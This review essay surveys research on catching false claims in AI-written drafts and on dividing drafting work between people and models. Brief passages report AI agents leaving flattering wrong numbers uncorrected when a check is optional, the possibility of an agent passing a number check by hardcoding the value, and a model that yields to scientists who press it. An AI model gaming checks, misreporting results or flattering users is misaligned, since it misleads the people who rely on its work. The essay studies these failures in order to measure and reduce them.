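Min and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2023 with FActScore, which compared biographies with Wikipedia. In 2024 Wei and colleagues extended it to other subjects with SAFE, which also rewrites vague claims, drops irrelevant ones and searches the web. According to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), SAFE can need up to 13 calls to a language model or search engine for a single claim. At that rate, 200 claims could take 2,600.

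Every step can fail. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues ran VeriScore, a successor to SAFE, twice on the same texts. For more than half of the texts, the two runs produced different lists of claims, and a claim that isn't on the list doesn't get checked.

In the second step, the software had to turn "ten years later" into a date, and it added ten to the wrong year. If it had written "ten years after founding it", the claim would have been correct. The report counts two false claims, although the sentence contains one wrong date.

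When software checks a draft against retrieved sources, the result depends on where it searches. Amatya and colleagues checked claims in biographies and found that the person's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of those that a web search had supported. But a web search can also support a false claim, by returning a page with the same mistake as the draft.

Even with the right page, a model can misjudge a claim. Zheng and colleagues give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a page about it mentions both years and a model can easily pick the wrong one.

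Many checkers also report only "supported" or "unsupported", so a true claim without evidence gets the same label as a false one. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a system that separates refuted claims from those with insufficient evidence. This helps an editor, because the evidence against a refuted claim usually supplies the correction, while a claim with insufficient evidence needs more research. Neither label covers omissions, because the system starts from the claims in the draft.

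Some checkers for research reports look only at citations, so they miss uncited claims and errors in the sources. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes a system that looks for evidence on each checkable statement and uses the surrounding text to avoid misreading it. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark tests the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

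### How many unsupported claims get through

Zheng and colleagues compared several checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of 6,954 claims labeled by human annotators. The table shows how many of the unsupported claims each checker wrongly passed. The number of searches is an average over this set and a second one.

| Checker | Unsupported claims passed | Searches per text |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 66% | 107 |
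| VeriScore | 50% | 19 |
| FActScore | 47% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 42% | 0 |
| VeriFastScore | 36% | 16 |
| EAVer | 36% | 3 |

EAVer, the researchers' own system, groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses the evidence it finds. This greatly reduces searching, but EAVer still passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. On the second set, it passed 42% and Opus 4.8 passed 69%. The real shares may be higher because the comparison leaves out claims that a checker failed to extract.

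The 64% catch rate for unsupported claims is close to the 60% assumed for the editor in the earlier example. A current model would probably do better, since the older pipelines used GPT-4.1 and this version of EAVer used a model with only 8 billion parameters.

Amatya and colleagues found the opposite weakness in VeriScore: it accepted few bad claims but rejected many good ones. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. Where their labels agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. The two studies used different texts and ran the check with different models, so neither establishes VeriScore's general accuracy.

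The labels are also uncertain. The two annotators agreed on only 78% of the claims, and *DeepFact* reports that even specialists were unreliable when they labelled claims in research reports. The correct answers in its benchmark are therefore provisional and change when someone produces stronger evidence.

### Twenty-three flags for three errors

Suppose a checker flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. In the article with 200 claims, four of them false, it will flag 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 false claims and 0.1 × 196 = 19.6 true ones. The editor gets about 23 flags, and about three of them mark real errors.

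True claims outnumber false ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The table shows the effect of improving the checker or the draft.

| False claims among the 200 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Real errors among the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 10% | 3.2 of 22.8 (14%) |
| 4 | 95% | 10% | 3.8 of 23.4 (16%) |
| 4 | 80% | 2% | 3.2 of 7.1 (45%) |
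| 1 | 80% | 10% | 0.8 of 20.7 (4%) |

Reducing false alarms makes the flags much more trustworthy, but catching more errors barely affects how trustworthy they are. A better writing model makes the flags less trustworthy, as it does the editor's own doubts.

VeriScore's 65% is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a good draft, because the figure comes from texts with many unsupported claims, written by versions of a small model. The audit included equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so its results imply that VeriScore wrongly rejects roughly 27% of true claims. In the 200-claim article, it would raise about 52 false alarms, compared with four real errors.

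Even so, checking only the 23 flagged claims can save a lot of work. At five minutes per claim, it would take the editor just under two hours, compared with almost 17 hours for the whole article. That is about 36 minutes for each error found, instead of more than four hours. But the saving depends on the editor checking every flagged claim, even after the first ten turn out to be false alarms.

### Repeated answers and signals inside the model

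A model that has to guess a date may guess differently each time. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, uses this by generating several answers and looking for contradictions between them. The remedy Kalai and colleagues tested, asking twice and abstaining if the answers differ, is a simple version of the same idea.

A related method, semantic entropy, measures how much the answers disagree in meaning. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the steps. The software collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

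H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all ten answers give 1978 as the founding year, H is 0. If five give 1978, three give 1987 and two give 1979, H is about 1.03, which suggests that the model is guessing.

A model that has learned a wrong date will repeat it, though, and H will again be 0. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the method detects only confabulations, a subset of hallucinations in which the false answer varies from one attempt to the next.

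Long texts are harder to check, because two drafts of an article may not mention the same details. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version that takes one claim, checks whether each of 25 other drafts supports it, contradicts it or doesn't address it, and calculates H for these three groups. H is 0 if all 25 drafts support the claim, but also if they all contradict it or none of them addresses it. An invented detail that appears in a single draft could therefore look as safe as a fact that appears in all of them. An editor would need to see the three counts as well as H.

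Researchers can also look for signs of error in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared probes with written verdicts in pairs of open models. When they set both methods to accept the same share of claims, 13.3% of false claims were accepted by both models' written verdicts, and 9.1% by both models' probes.

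Probes read a statement in a single pass, so they take less computation than generating many answers. But they need access to the inside of the model, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. They also have to work on unfamiliar subjects. Gorbett and colleagues trained detectors to pick out the false claims that both models had accepted. On familiar datasets, the best detector ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On new datasets, detectors did so only 64% to 66% of the time. On SALT, the probabilities that models assigned to their own words were similarly weak evidence of which items were wrong.

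### A hundred planted errors

An editor can also ask a model to review the whole draft. To measure how well this works, Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers. He based them on a list of 62 types of error, from wrong statistics to unjustified conclusions about causes. His first set was too easy for the leading models, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important passages. In one paper, he removed the sentence that explained how the authors had calculated their main measure.

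Between March and June 2026, he ran the papers through versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. A language model then compared the comments from these systems with the list of planted errors.

| System | Planted errors caught | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 66 | 704 |
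| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

The general models together caught 91 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The remaining seven were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. He notes that a careful reviewer would ask about it.

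GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper and Refine.ink about $50, but Refine.ink found the most errors that no other system caught. Litvak warns against reading much into differences of a few errors.

The study didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made about 51 comments per paper, of which about seven matched a planted error. The other 44 may include real faults in the original papers as well as imaginary ones. Pooling the comments from all eleven systems in Litvak's ranking gives 3,641, or about 364 per paper, although many must have repeated one another. Someone would have to sort through them to find the 93 planted errors they caught.

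Litvak didn't check every planted error by hand, and he doesn't know how closely his errors resemble those in real papers. But he cites a University of Chicago study that used the same method in eight subject areas, and the best set-up in that study found 71.6% of the errors.

The wording of the editor's request also affects how many errors a model finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports a test of two older open models on 145 errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review and 22.2% when explicitly asked to verify the paper. With the ordinary request, neither model detected any case where a paper described a trend as going the wrong way.

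### Does a similar model miss the same errors?

Litvak's systems did well together because they missed different errors. Running the same model three times found nothing new. This suggests a checker should use a different model from the one that wrote the draft, but other studies show that a different model isn't always enough.

Suppose one model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and another accepts p₂. The share that both accept is

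p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the shares are 10% and 5% and the errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, they both accept about 2.5%, five times as many. In the worst case, the first model accepts everything that the second one wrongly accepts, and 5% get past both.

Gorbett and colleagues measured this with 15 open models from five families. With one type of probe, the correlation averaged 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (9.8%), and with another type of probe it was slightly higher (8.9% against 8.4%). The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a checker's accuracy matters more than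 its family.

All the models in this experiment judged the same fixed claims. The researchers think errors may be more strongly correlated when one model checks text that another wrote.

They also describe how to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking the models about a claim and its opposite separately. If both models accept that 61 is less than 72 and also accept that 61 is greater than 72, both must be wrong about one of the two claims. The method doesn't work if both models consistently choose the wrong statement. For example, if both accept 1987 as the founding year and reject the correct year, 1978, their answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

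Models also often miss errors in their own text. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites an experiment with 14 open models in which an average of 64.5% of the models' own errors remained after they checked their work, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. An editor can therefore run the check in a new conversation, but the benefit may be small. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song found no significant difference between reviews in the original conversation and in a new one.

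Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions caught 42.7% of the errors. One such review and one by a different model caught 56.7%, but this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 caught, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The small model Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than the model that wrote the text.

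Some evidence suggests that models differ more. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded research tasks, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on average. But some models were strict and others lenient. A strict model that rejects good work and a lenient one that accepts bad work make different errors, so the low overlap doesn't show that either would catch a false claim the other misses.

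Adding more judges brings diminishing returns. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Looking up references and recomputing numbers

A program can check some claims without a language model. It can look up a reference in a catalogue, as the audits of scientific papers did, which works better than asking a model whether the reference looks real. When *HALLMARK* (2026) tested three models as reference checkers, the models detected 66% to 73% of the entries that GPT-5.1 had generated, a lower rate than for entries from any other source.

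Software can detect some wrong numbers by checking them against other figures in the same document. The GRIM test checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible for the number of values averaged. If 20 people rate something from 1 to 5, their total is a whole number, so the average can be 3.45 (69/20) or 3.50 (70/20), but not 3.48. The program statcheck recalculates statistical results from other figures printed beside them. Neither can detect a wrong number that fits the figures around it.

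Software can do more if the original data are available. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, November 2026) presents a tool for AI agents that write scientific papers from experimental results. For every number it writes, the agent also writes a "recipe", a few lines of code that calculate the unrounded value from the raw data. The tool runs the recipe and compares the result with the text. If the draft gives an accuracy of 84.8% and the recipe returns 81.8421, the number fails the check.

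The recipe must read at least one raw data file that hasn't changed since the session began, and it mustn't contain the printed number. Otherwise an agent could write "84.8" into the recipe and pass.

Nguyen and Bagci first tested whether an ordinary AI reviewer could do this job. In each of 60 recent papers, they changed five numbers to contradict the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews mentioned at least one of the wrong numbers, but the papers' scores fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the three reviewing models, that was less than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. An agent that revises a paper until its score stops rising would therefore gain little by correcting the numbers.

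They then examined 300 numbers that agents had added or changed during revision. Two models audited all 300 and agreed that 13 were wrong and 193 were correct. The rest were in dispute or weren't claims.

| Checking method | Errors caught (of 13) | Correct numbers flagged (of 193) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a matching value in stored results | 1 | 22 |
| Rerun the agent's recipe | 12 | 24 |

The search failed because most of the numbers were newly calculated and weren't stored anywhere. Rerunning the recipes worked far better, but by this count two thirds of its flags were still false alarms, because only a few of the numbers were wrong.

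People also recalculated 122 of the numbers by hand and found 16 errors, of which the recipes caught 14. In one of the two they missed, the text gave 14 data series when only 12 were distinct, and the recipe had counted all 14. A recipe that subtracted 15 from 20 would also miss the wrong "5%" in the dropout example.

### When the number check should run

The main experiment compared running the check at different points. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 draft papers, up to six in each. About two thirds of the errors made the paper's own method look better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each draft in response to an AI review.

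| Set-up | Errors left per paper | Steps the agent took |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| The agent could run the check if it chose to | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals of edits, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus audited the finished paper and returned it for correction | 0.12 | 14.0, plus 18.6 for the audit |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of edits with wrong numbers | 0 | 19.9 |
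| Software filled in each number from its recipe | 0 | 7.8 |

Offering Sonnet the check made almost no difference, but running it automatically removed every planted error. The random refusals show that interrupting the agent and making it look again did not cause the improvement. Sending the agent a simple message worked as well as refusing the edit and took fewer than half as many steps.

The audit at the end came close, but it also led the agent to change 14 numbers that were correct according to their recipes. Thirteen of them came from one paper, where the auditor counted a different set of models from the one the recipe specified.

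Nguyen and Bagci also told the agent that the lead author didn't want the headline results weakened. With automatic messages or refusals, it still corrected every flattering error. Of three other models, Sonnet left about half of the planted errors when the check was optional, the smaller Claude Haiku left about one in seven, and Opus left none. With automatic messages, none of the three left any.

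The recipes also reduced the number of new figures the agents added to each paper, from about 31 without the rule to between 10 and 13 with it. An editor therefore has fewer figures to check, though readers may get fewer useful analyses.

The test favoured the tool, because every planted error replaced a number that already had a correct recipe. All the agents were versions of Claude. Most importantly, PaperAnchor needs raw data. It could protect a company's report on its own sales figures, but it couldn't check the year Anna Lind founded her company, because there is no data file from which to recalculate it.

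### Leaving out what the model doesn't know

Two papers from May 2026 describe ways to prevent false claims during writing. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) let a reasoning model explore freely but taught it to keep doubtful material out of its answer.

To create training examples, the researchers used VeriScore to check each step of a model's reasoning and labelled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer, removing or toning down whatever depended on unreliable steps. In 1,000 examples, this raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. They then trained smaller models on these examples so that the models would label their own steps and write the more cautious answer without outside help.

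A score from 0 to 100 rewarded both accuracy and the number of correct claims. The average across five benchmarks rose from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Training Qwen3-14B to refuse whole questions lowered its score to 44.2, because a refusal also withholds the correct claims the model could have made.

The cautious answers were much shorter, by 56% to 63% for the three Qwen models. An editor would have fewer claims to check but might not notice what the model had left out.

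Giving the model documents helped far more than the new training did. On biographies, Qwen3-14B scored 43.5 without documents and 87.6 with them. The training raised the first score to 54.7 and the second to 89.9, so someone who can supply good sources has much less to gain from it.

Such training also may not work as well elsewhere. Luo and colleagues used VeriScore both to label the training examples and to score the results, so the models may partly have learned to score well on VeriScore. Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of any of five other methods of training models to be more factual. When they applied all five to the same small model, none improved it substantially.

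One of those methods achieved the highest accuracy on biographies by making an average of only 0.6 claims in each. Another rewarded true claims even when they were irrelevant to the question, and 36% of its biographies contained irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues used smaller training budgets than the original studies, so the methods may work better than these results suggest. Still, shortening a text or padding it with irrelevant facts can raise its factuality score.

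### Keeping the evidence close

The other paper starts from the observation that models use information more reliably when it appears close to the words they are writing. In a long session, a fact from an early search may be thousands of words away by the time the model needs it. In *Micro-Macro Retrieval*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to save important facts in a small store as they research, each under a short label. When the model writes its answer, it fetches the relevant fact and puts it directly before the words that depend on it.

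The gains were small. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, a 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer 24.1% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the best earlier method. On HotpotQA, another question set, the score rose from 43.5% to 44.1%, and a smaller model did very slightly worse than before. The method added one or two quick look-ups per question and increased the average running time by less than 10%.

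Feng and colleagues also tried giving the model all its saved facts at once, just before the answer. The model then scored 23.4% on MuSiQue, so more than half of the small improvement remained even though the model didn't fetch each fact when it used it.

The researchers tested short answers to quiz questions, not articles. The advantage persisted when they combined two or three questions into one request, which suggests that the method could be more useful in longer texts. But it can't correct a bad source. If the model saves the wrong founding year, such as 1987, keeping that year close to the sentence makes it more likely to appear in the article.

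## How should the work be divided between person and model?

A person and a model can divide the work on a document in four main ways. First, the model can write a full draft for the person to edit. Second, in staged drafting, the person approves the question, the sources, an evidence table (the claims the text will make, each with the passage that supports it) and an outline. The model then writes the prose, and the person checks it one section at a time. Third, the person can write the draft and use the model as a critic and copy-editor. Fourth, the model can write the draft while separate software checks it, and the person judges the claims the software flags.

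| Stage | Full draft, then editing | Staged drafting | Person drafts | Full draft, then software checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Person, in the prompt | Person approves | Person | Person, in the prompt |
| Sources and evidence | Model chooses | Model proposes, person approves | Person chooses | Model chooses |
| Outline | Model | Model proposes, person approves | Person | Model |
| Prose | Model | Model, one section at a time | Person | Model |
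| Checking | Person reads the finished text | Person compares each section with the evidence table | Model criticises, person decides | Software flags claims, person rules on them |

### Editing a full draft

A full draft can need little editing and still not save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They rated the drafts 4.86 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant equal to their own usual reports, and changed only about 8% of the content. But they reported no significant time savings, because they were responsible for the reports and had to verify everything.

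Editing improves style. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, had 18 professional writers edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction by models from 2024. The writers made between seven and eight edits per paragraph. Expert readers generally preferred paragraphs edited by the writers to those edited by a model, and liked the unedited ones least. The experiment didn't test whether editors removed false statements.

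A writer's satisfaction is a poor guide to the result. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that people who relied heavily on a model for an essay found their writing less creative and less like their own voice than people who wrote without a model did, but were about as satisfied with it.

### Does an outline make a draft more accurate?

Several automatic systems plan an article before writing it. STORM (2024) has a model generate questions about a topic from several perspectives, gathers answers from the web and builds an outline from them. *RAPID* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares STORM with other methods on 100 Wikipedia topics. The paper's own system, also called RAPID, searches the web before it makes an outline. It then works out which sections depend on others and uses those dependencies to decide the order in which it writes them.

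The table shows what share of the claims in an article passed a factuality check, and how many claims the average article made.

| Method | Qwen-Max | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then write | 46.5% of 194 | 57.5% of 103 | 56.8% of 129 |
| Outline, then search for each section | 43.9% of 396 | 52.4% of 125 | 46.2% of 261 |
| STORM | 44.3% of 441 | 48.0% of 396 | 45.6% of 398 |
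| RAPID without the planned order | 46.8% of 465 | 53.8% of 311 | 45.0% of 365 |
| RAPID | 51.1% of 494 | 54.7% of 338 | 48.8% of 448 |

With all three models, adding an outline to a simple search lowered the share of claims that passed. The articles also became longer, so the outline may not have caused the drop, but an outline evidently doesn't make a text accurate by itself. With GPT-4o, RAPID's average article had about 219 claims that passed and 229 that didn't, compared with 73 and 56 for the simple search. Readers get more information from the longer article, but an editor has four times as many doubtful claims to deal with. The models are too old for these pass rates to describe current drafts.

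RAPID's planned order helped a little, adding 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points. Gu and colleagues also illustrate why searching before outlining helps. A model that has no information about LK-99, a material some researchers claimed was a superconductor, may mistake it for a robotic arm. If other models in the discussion accept this, the discussion will turn to how many joints the arm has, and the outline will be wrong from the start.

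Systems from 2026 mostly gather evidence first too. In *FS-Researcher* (2026), one agent compiles notes, and a second writes from them without web access. The second agent writes one section per session and checks it against a list before starting the next, because reports written in one go tended to read like lists of facts with little analysis.

These systems differ in whether the outline stays fixed. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes planners that read some sources and look for omissions before they settle the structure. The structure then doesn't change while other agents research the sections, so a topic missing from the plan will probably stay missing. The system in *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) instead starts with the main headings, drafts the text, and then decides whether any section needs expanding. This is closer to how people write, since they often notice a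 gap in an argument only when they try to write it down. But an outline that keeps changing is harder for a person to approve.

### Tests of early approval

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of when to involve a person. Research agents wrote reports on 100 topics from deliberately shortened requests, with and without the chance to ask what the user wanted. For 30 of the topics and two models, the agents could ask questions at only one stage at a time. Scores out of 100 measure how closely each report matched a target report.

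| When the agent could ask questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| While planning | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| During research | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Before writing the report | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| At all three stages | 78.4 | 63.2 |

Questions during planning raised the score about four to five times as much as questions just before writing, though each stage allowed only one round. Asking at every stage worked best. But across all 100 topics and seven models, asking questions made the report worse in about a fifth of cases.

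A language model that could see the target report answered most of the questions. Two people answered the questions for ten topics, and scores rose about as much as they did with the model's answers. The main limitation is that a report can match the target's scope and emphasis but get its facts wrong. The experiment therefore shows that early approval helps a model write the report the user wants, but not that it reduces false claims.

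*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial in which thirteen climate scientists used a tool based on Google's Gemini to write a report on whether a major system of Atlantic currents is stable. The tool proposed an outline, and the scientists nearly tripled its length before approving it. Gemini then drafted the sections, the scientists revised them in small groups, and a few of them checked the assembled report.

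| Phase | Time logged | Length before and after the scientists' work |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 5 h 17 min | 798 to 2,107 words |
| Sections | 33 h 48 min | 3,475 to 8,269 words |
| Whole report | 7 h 28 min | 7,787 to 7,918 words |

The scientists kept most of the model's text but contributed 58% of the final content. The number of references rose from 26 to 79 as they worked on the sections. They spent nearly 15 hours on the section about whether the currents have already slowed, so their time went mainly to weighing evidence. Buck and colleagues found that the model was poor at combining quantitative data and identifying caveats, and tended to agree with scientists when they pressed it.

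The participants estimated that such a report would normally take 100 to 200 hours. This is weak evidence that the system saved time, since nobody wrote a comparable report without it and the participants co-wrote the paper. The process also differed from full staging, because the model drafted the sections before matching them with sources.

None of these experiments tested whether having people approve an evidence table and an outline leads to fewer false claims than having them edit a full draft. The case for the complete process therefore rests partly on where errors arise. A bad source can cause errors before the model starts writing, an early mistake can affect later calculations, and nothing in the finished text shows what was left out. Some parts of the process have more direct support. Checking each scene before writing the next reduced contradictions in long stories, summarising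 in chunks kept the endings more faithful, and PaperAnchor's automatic checks after each edit removed every planted error. A person who approves each stage would probably get some of the same benefit, but people get tired and may approve a plausible table as readily as a plausible draft.

### One short brief, stage by stage

Suppose an official is using staged drafting to write a one-page brief for a school district on whether to pay for tutoring, which would cost £200 per pupil. The district already runs a mentoring programme, which costs £10,000 for each pupil it keeps in school.

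The model's suggested question is "Does tutoring reduce dropout?" The official changes this to "Would tutoring keep more pupils in school for the money than mentoring does?", so the brief now has to cover costs as well as effects.

The model lists four sources: a small study, a press release about it, the district's budget and an evaluation of the mentoring programme. The official removes the press release because it adds no evidence, and asks the model for studies that found little or no effect. The model finds a larger study that found a much smaller effect. The pupils in that study were older, so the official asks a specialist whether it is relevant, then decides to include it.

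**The evidence table.** The model proposes each claim together with its support, and the official opens the sources and decides what to keep.

| Proposed claim | Support | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| In the small study, dropout fell by 8 percentage points | Results table: 20% without tutoring, 12% with it | Keep, and don't write "8%" |
| In the large study, it fell by 1 point | Results table: 20% without tutoring, 19% with it | Keep, and mention the pupils' ages |
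| Together, the studies suggest a fall of about 1.4 points | Average weighted by the studies' precision | Keep, and show the calculation |
| Tutoring costs £200 per pupil | District budget | Keep |
| Tutoring makes pupils more confident | None found | Delete |

The official can already see that the recommendation depends on the large study. Based on the small study alone, tutoring would cost £200/0.08 = £2,500 for each pupil kept in school, a quarter of the cost of mentoring. With the combined estimate, it would cost about £14,000, more than mentoring.

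The model's outline puts the benefits first, then the costs, the recommendation and the limitations. The official moves the disagreement between the studies ahead of the costs, because readers need it to understand the cost estimate. The outline also lists the rows each paragraph may use.

The model's paragraph on the small study begins, "Tutoring cut dropout by 8% in a similar district." The official checks this against the table and finds two errors. Dropout fell by 8 percentage points, which is a 40% reduction, and nothing in the table shows that the district was similar. The official corrects the sentence before the model writes the cost paragraph, which uses the same figure.

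The official reads the assembled brief to check that the conclusion follows from the paragraphs before it. From this stage on, the model may suggest individual changes but not rewrite the brief, since a rewrite could damage sentences the official has already checked.

If the model had written the whole brief at once from its first list of sources, it could have recommended tutoring at £2,500 per pupil, with a genuine citation. But working in stages didn't guarantee a better result. If the official hadn't asked for studies with small effects, the recommendation would still have been misleading, even if every row in the table was correct.

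*Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) describes a stricter division of work. A person reads every source and writes notes under fixed headings, such as summary, strengths and limitations, and the model may only reorganise and summarise those notes. This makes it much harder for the model to bring in a claim from elsewhere, but the person has to do all the reading.

### The model as adviser

*Large Language Model in Creative Work* (Chen and Chan, 2024) compared people who used a model as a "ghostwriter", which wrote the main text, with those who used it as a "sounding board", which commented on what they had written. Experts and non-experts wrote advertisements, and the researchers counted the clicks the ads received on social media.

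Feedback improved the non-experts' advertisements. According to a later paper, *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), it closed the gap between them and the experts. Ghostwriting gave no significant benefit and made the experts' advertisements worse than those they wrote without AI. Chen and Chan attribute this to anchoring, as the model's draft drew experts towards generic solutions. The experiment used early models and measured clicks, which reflect how attractive an advertisement is, not whether it is true. Still, it shows that a model's draft can make an expert's work worse.

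*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google offered to authors before they submitted papers to two computing conferences, STOC and ICML. The system divides a paper into parts, gives more computing time to the harder ones, and searches the web to remove some false criticisms.

In a test on 26 published papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, the tool, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 89.7% of the errors. A single request to the same model found 55.2%. The conferences used an older model.

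| Authors' answer | STOC (124 authors) | ICML (733 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| It was mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| It found a substantial gap in the theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| It led them to run new experiments | not asked | 31% |

Nearly all these authors found the feedback helpful, although a large minority didn't consider it mostly factual. This makes sense if they knew their papers well enough to dismiss a false criticism in a few minutes. A false sentence in a model's draft, however, stays unless somebody removes it. Google was also evaluating its own tool, and only 857 authors answered the survey even though the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, so those who liked it may have been more likely to respond.

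Even a copy-editing request can change what a text claims. *C4*, a teaching module for economics students, recommends asking for specific edits instead of a rewrite. In its example, a student has found that information about city jobs made households less likely to migrate. The student's "best guess" is that the information made people more aware of the likely costs of migrating. The targeted edit, which the module presents as an improvement that keeps the student's voice, turns the "best guess" into a "best explanation" and adds that the information may have been discouraging. The student would need to notice both changes and decide whether the data support them.

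### Should the person or the model start?

How the work should be divided seems to depend on how much time there is. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people seven documents about a company that had polluted a town's water. Acting as city council members, the participants had to decide whether to accept the company's offer and explain their decision in an essay.

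Some participants could question a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the first third of the time, some only for the last third, some throughout, and some never. Half of all participants had 10 minutes, which felt rushed, and half had 30. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment of a source's reliability, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

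With 10 minutes, people scored 3.80 on average if they had the chatbot at the start, 3.49 if they had it throughout, and 2.75 if they never had it. But with 30 minutes, people who began alone tended to write better essays than those who started with the chatbot, and they gained much more from the extra time. Even with 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than people who worked without it.

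Someone who remembers less of the sources will find it harder to edit a draft based on them. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end presented the two sides more evenly than those who never had it, and made no fewer arguments. Writing first and asking the model for criticism afterwards therefore seems a good approach when there is time, though these results come from one task and an old model.

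*Timing Matters* (2025) found that people who consulted a model before thinking of their own supporting ideas ended up with ideas more similar to the model's and felt less ownership of the result. This suggests that in staged drafting, the person should write down a question and a few headings before looking at the model's suggestions.

### Drafts that software checks

The most developed systems of this kind check a draft while the model is still working on it. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), a writing agent produces a scientific paper and a map linking each claim to its source. A separate agent audits the paper in every round and flags numbers and conclusions that contradict the data or go beyond them. The auditor works on a read-only copy, so it can't alter the evidence.

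*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) gives the person a clearer role. The software records each claim with its evidence and labels that evidence as supporting, contradicting, mixed or missing. Supported claims stay in the draft, and the author decides what to do with the rest. On 2,335 test claims, this sent the right ones to the author much more reliably than simple methods such as comparing words. Those methods are a low standard, though, and if the software wrongly marks a claim as supported, the author isn't asked to review it and loses a chance to catch the error.

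Software can prevent some problems without a person's help. In *SearchArt* (2026), a program builds the reference list from the stored records of the evidence, so the writing model can't invent a title. The model can still cite a real source for a claim that the source doesn't support.

It's also risky to tell a reviewing model that a draft comes from a very reliable model. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer check business briefs, each containing nine figures, against companies' official filings. When the prompt understated the drafting model's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when the prompt gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none.

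### Time saved and errors let through

Four of the article's 200 claims are false. If an editor needs three minutes to find and read each source, checking every claim takes 10 hours. If the source passage is already attached to each claim and the editor needs one minute to compare them, checking takes 3 hours and 20 minutes.

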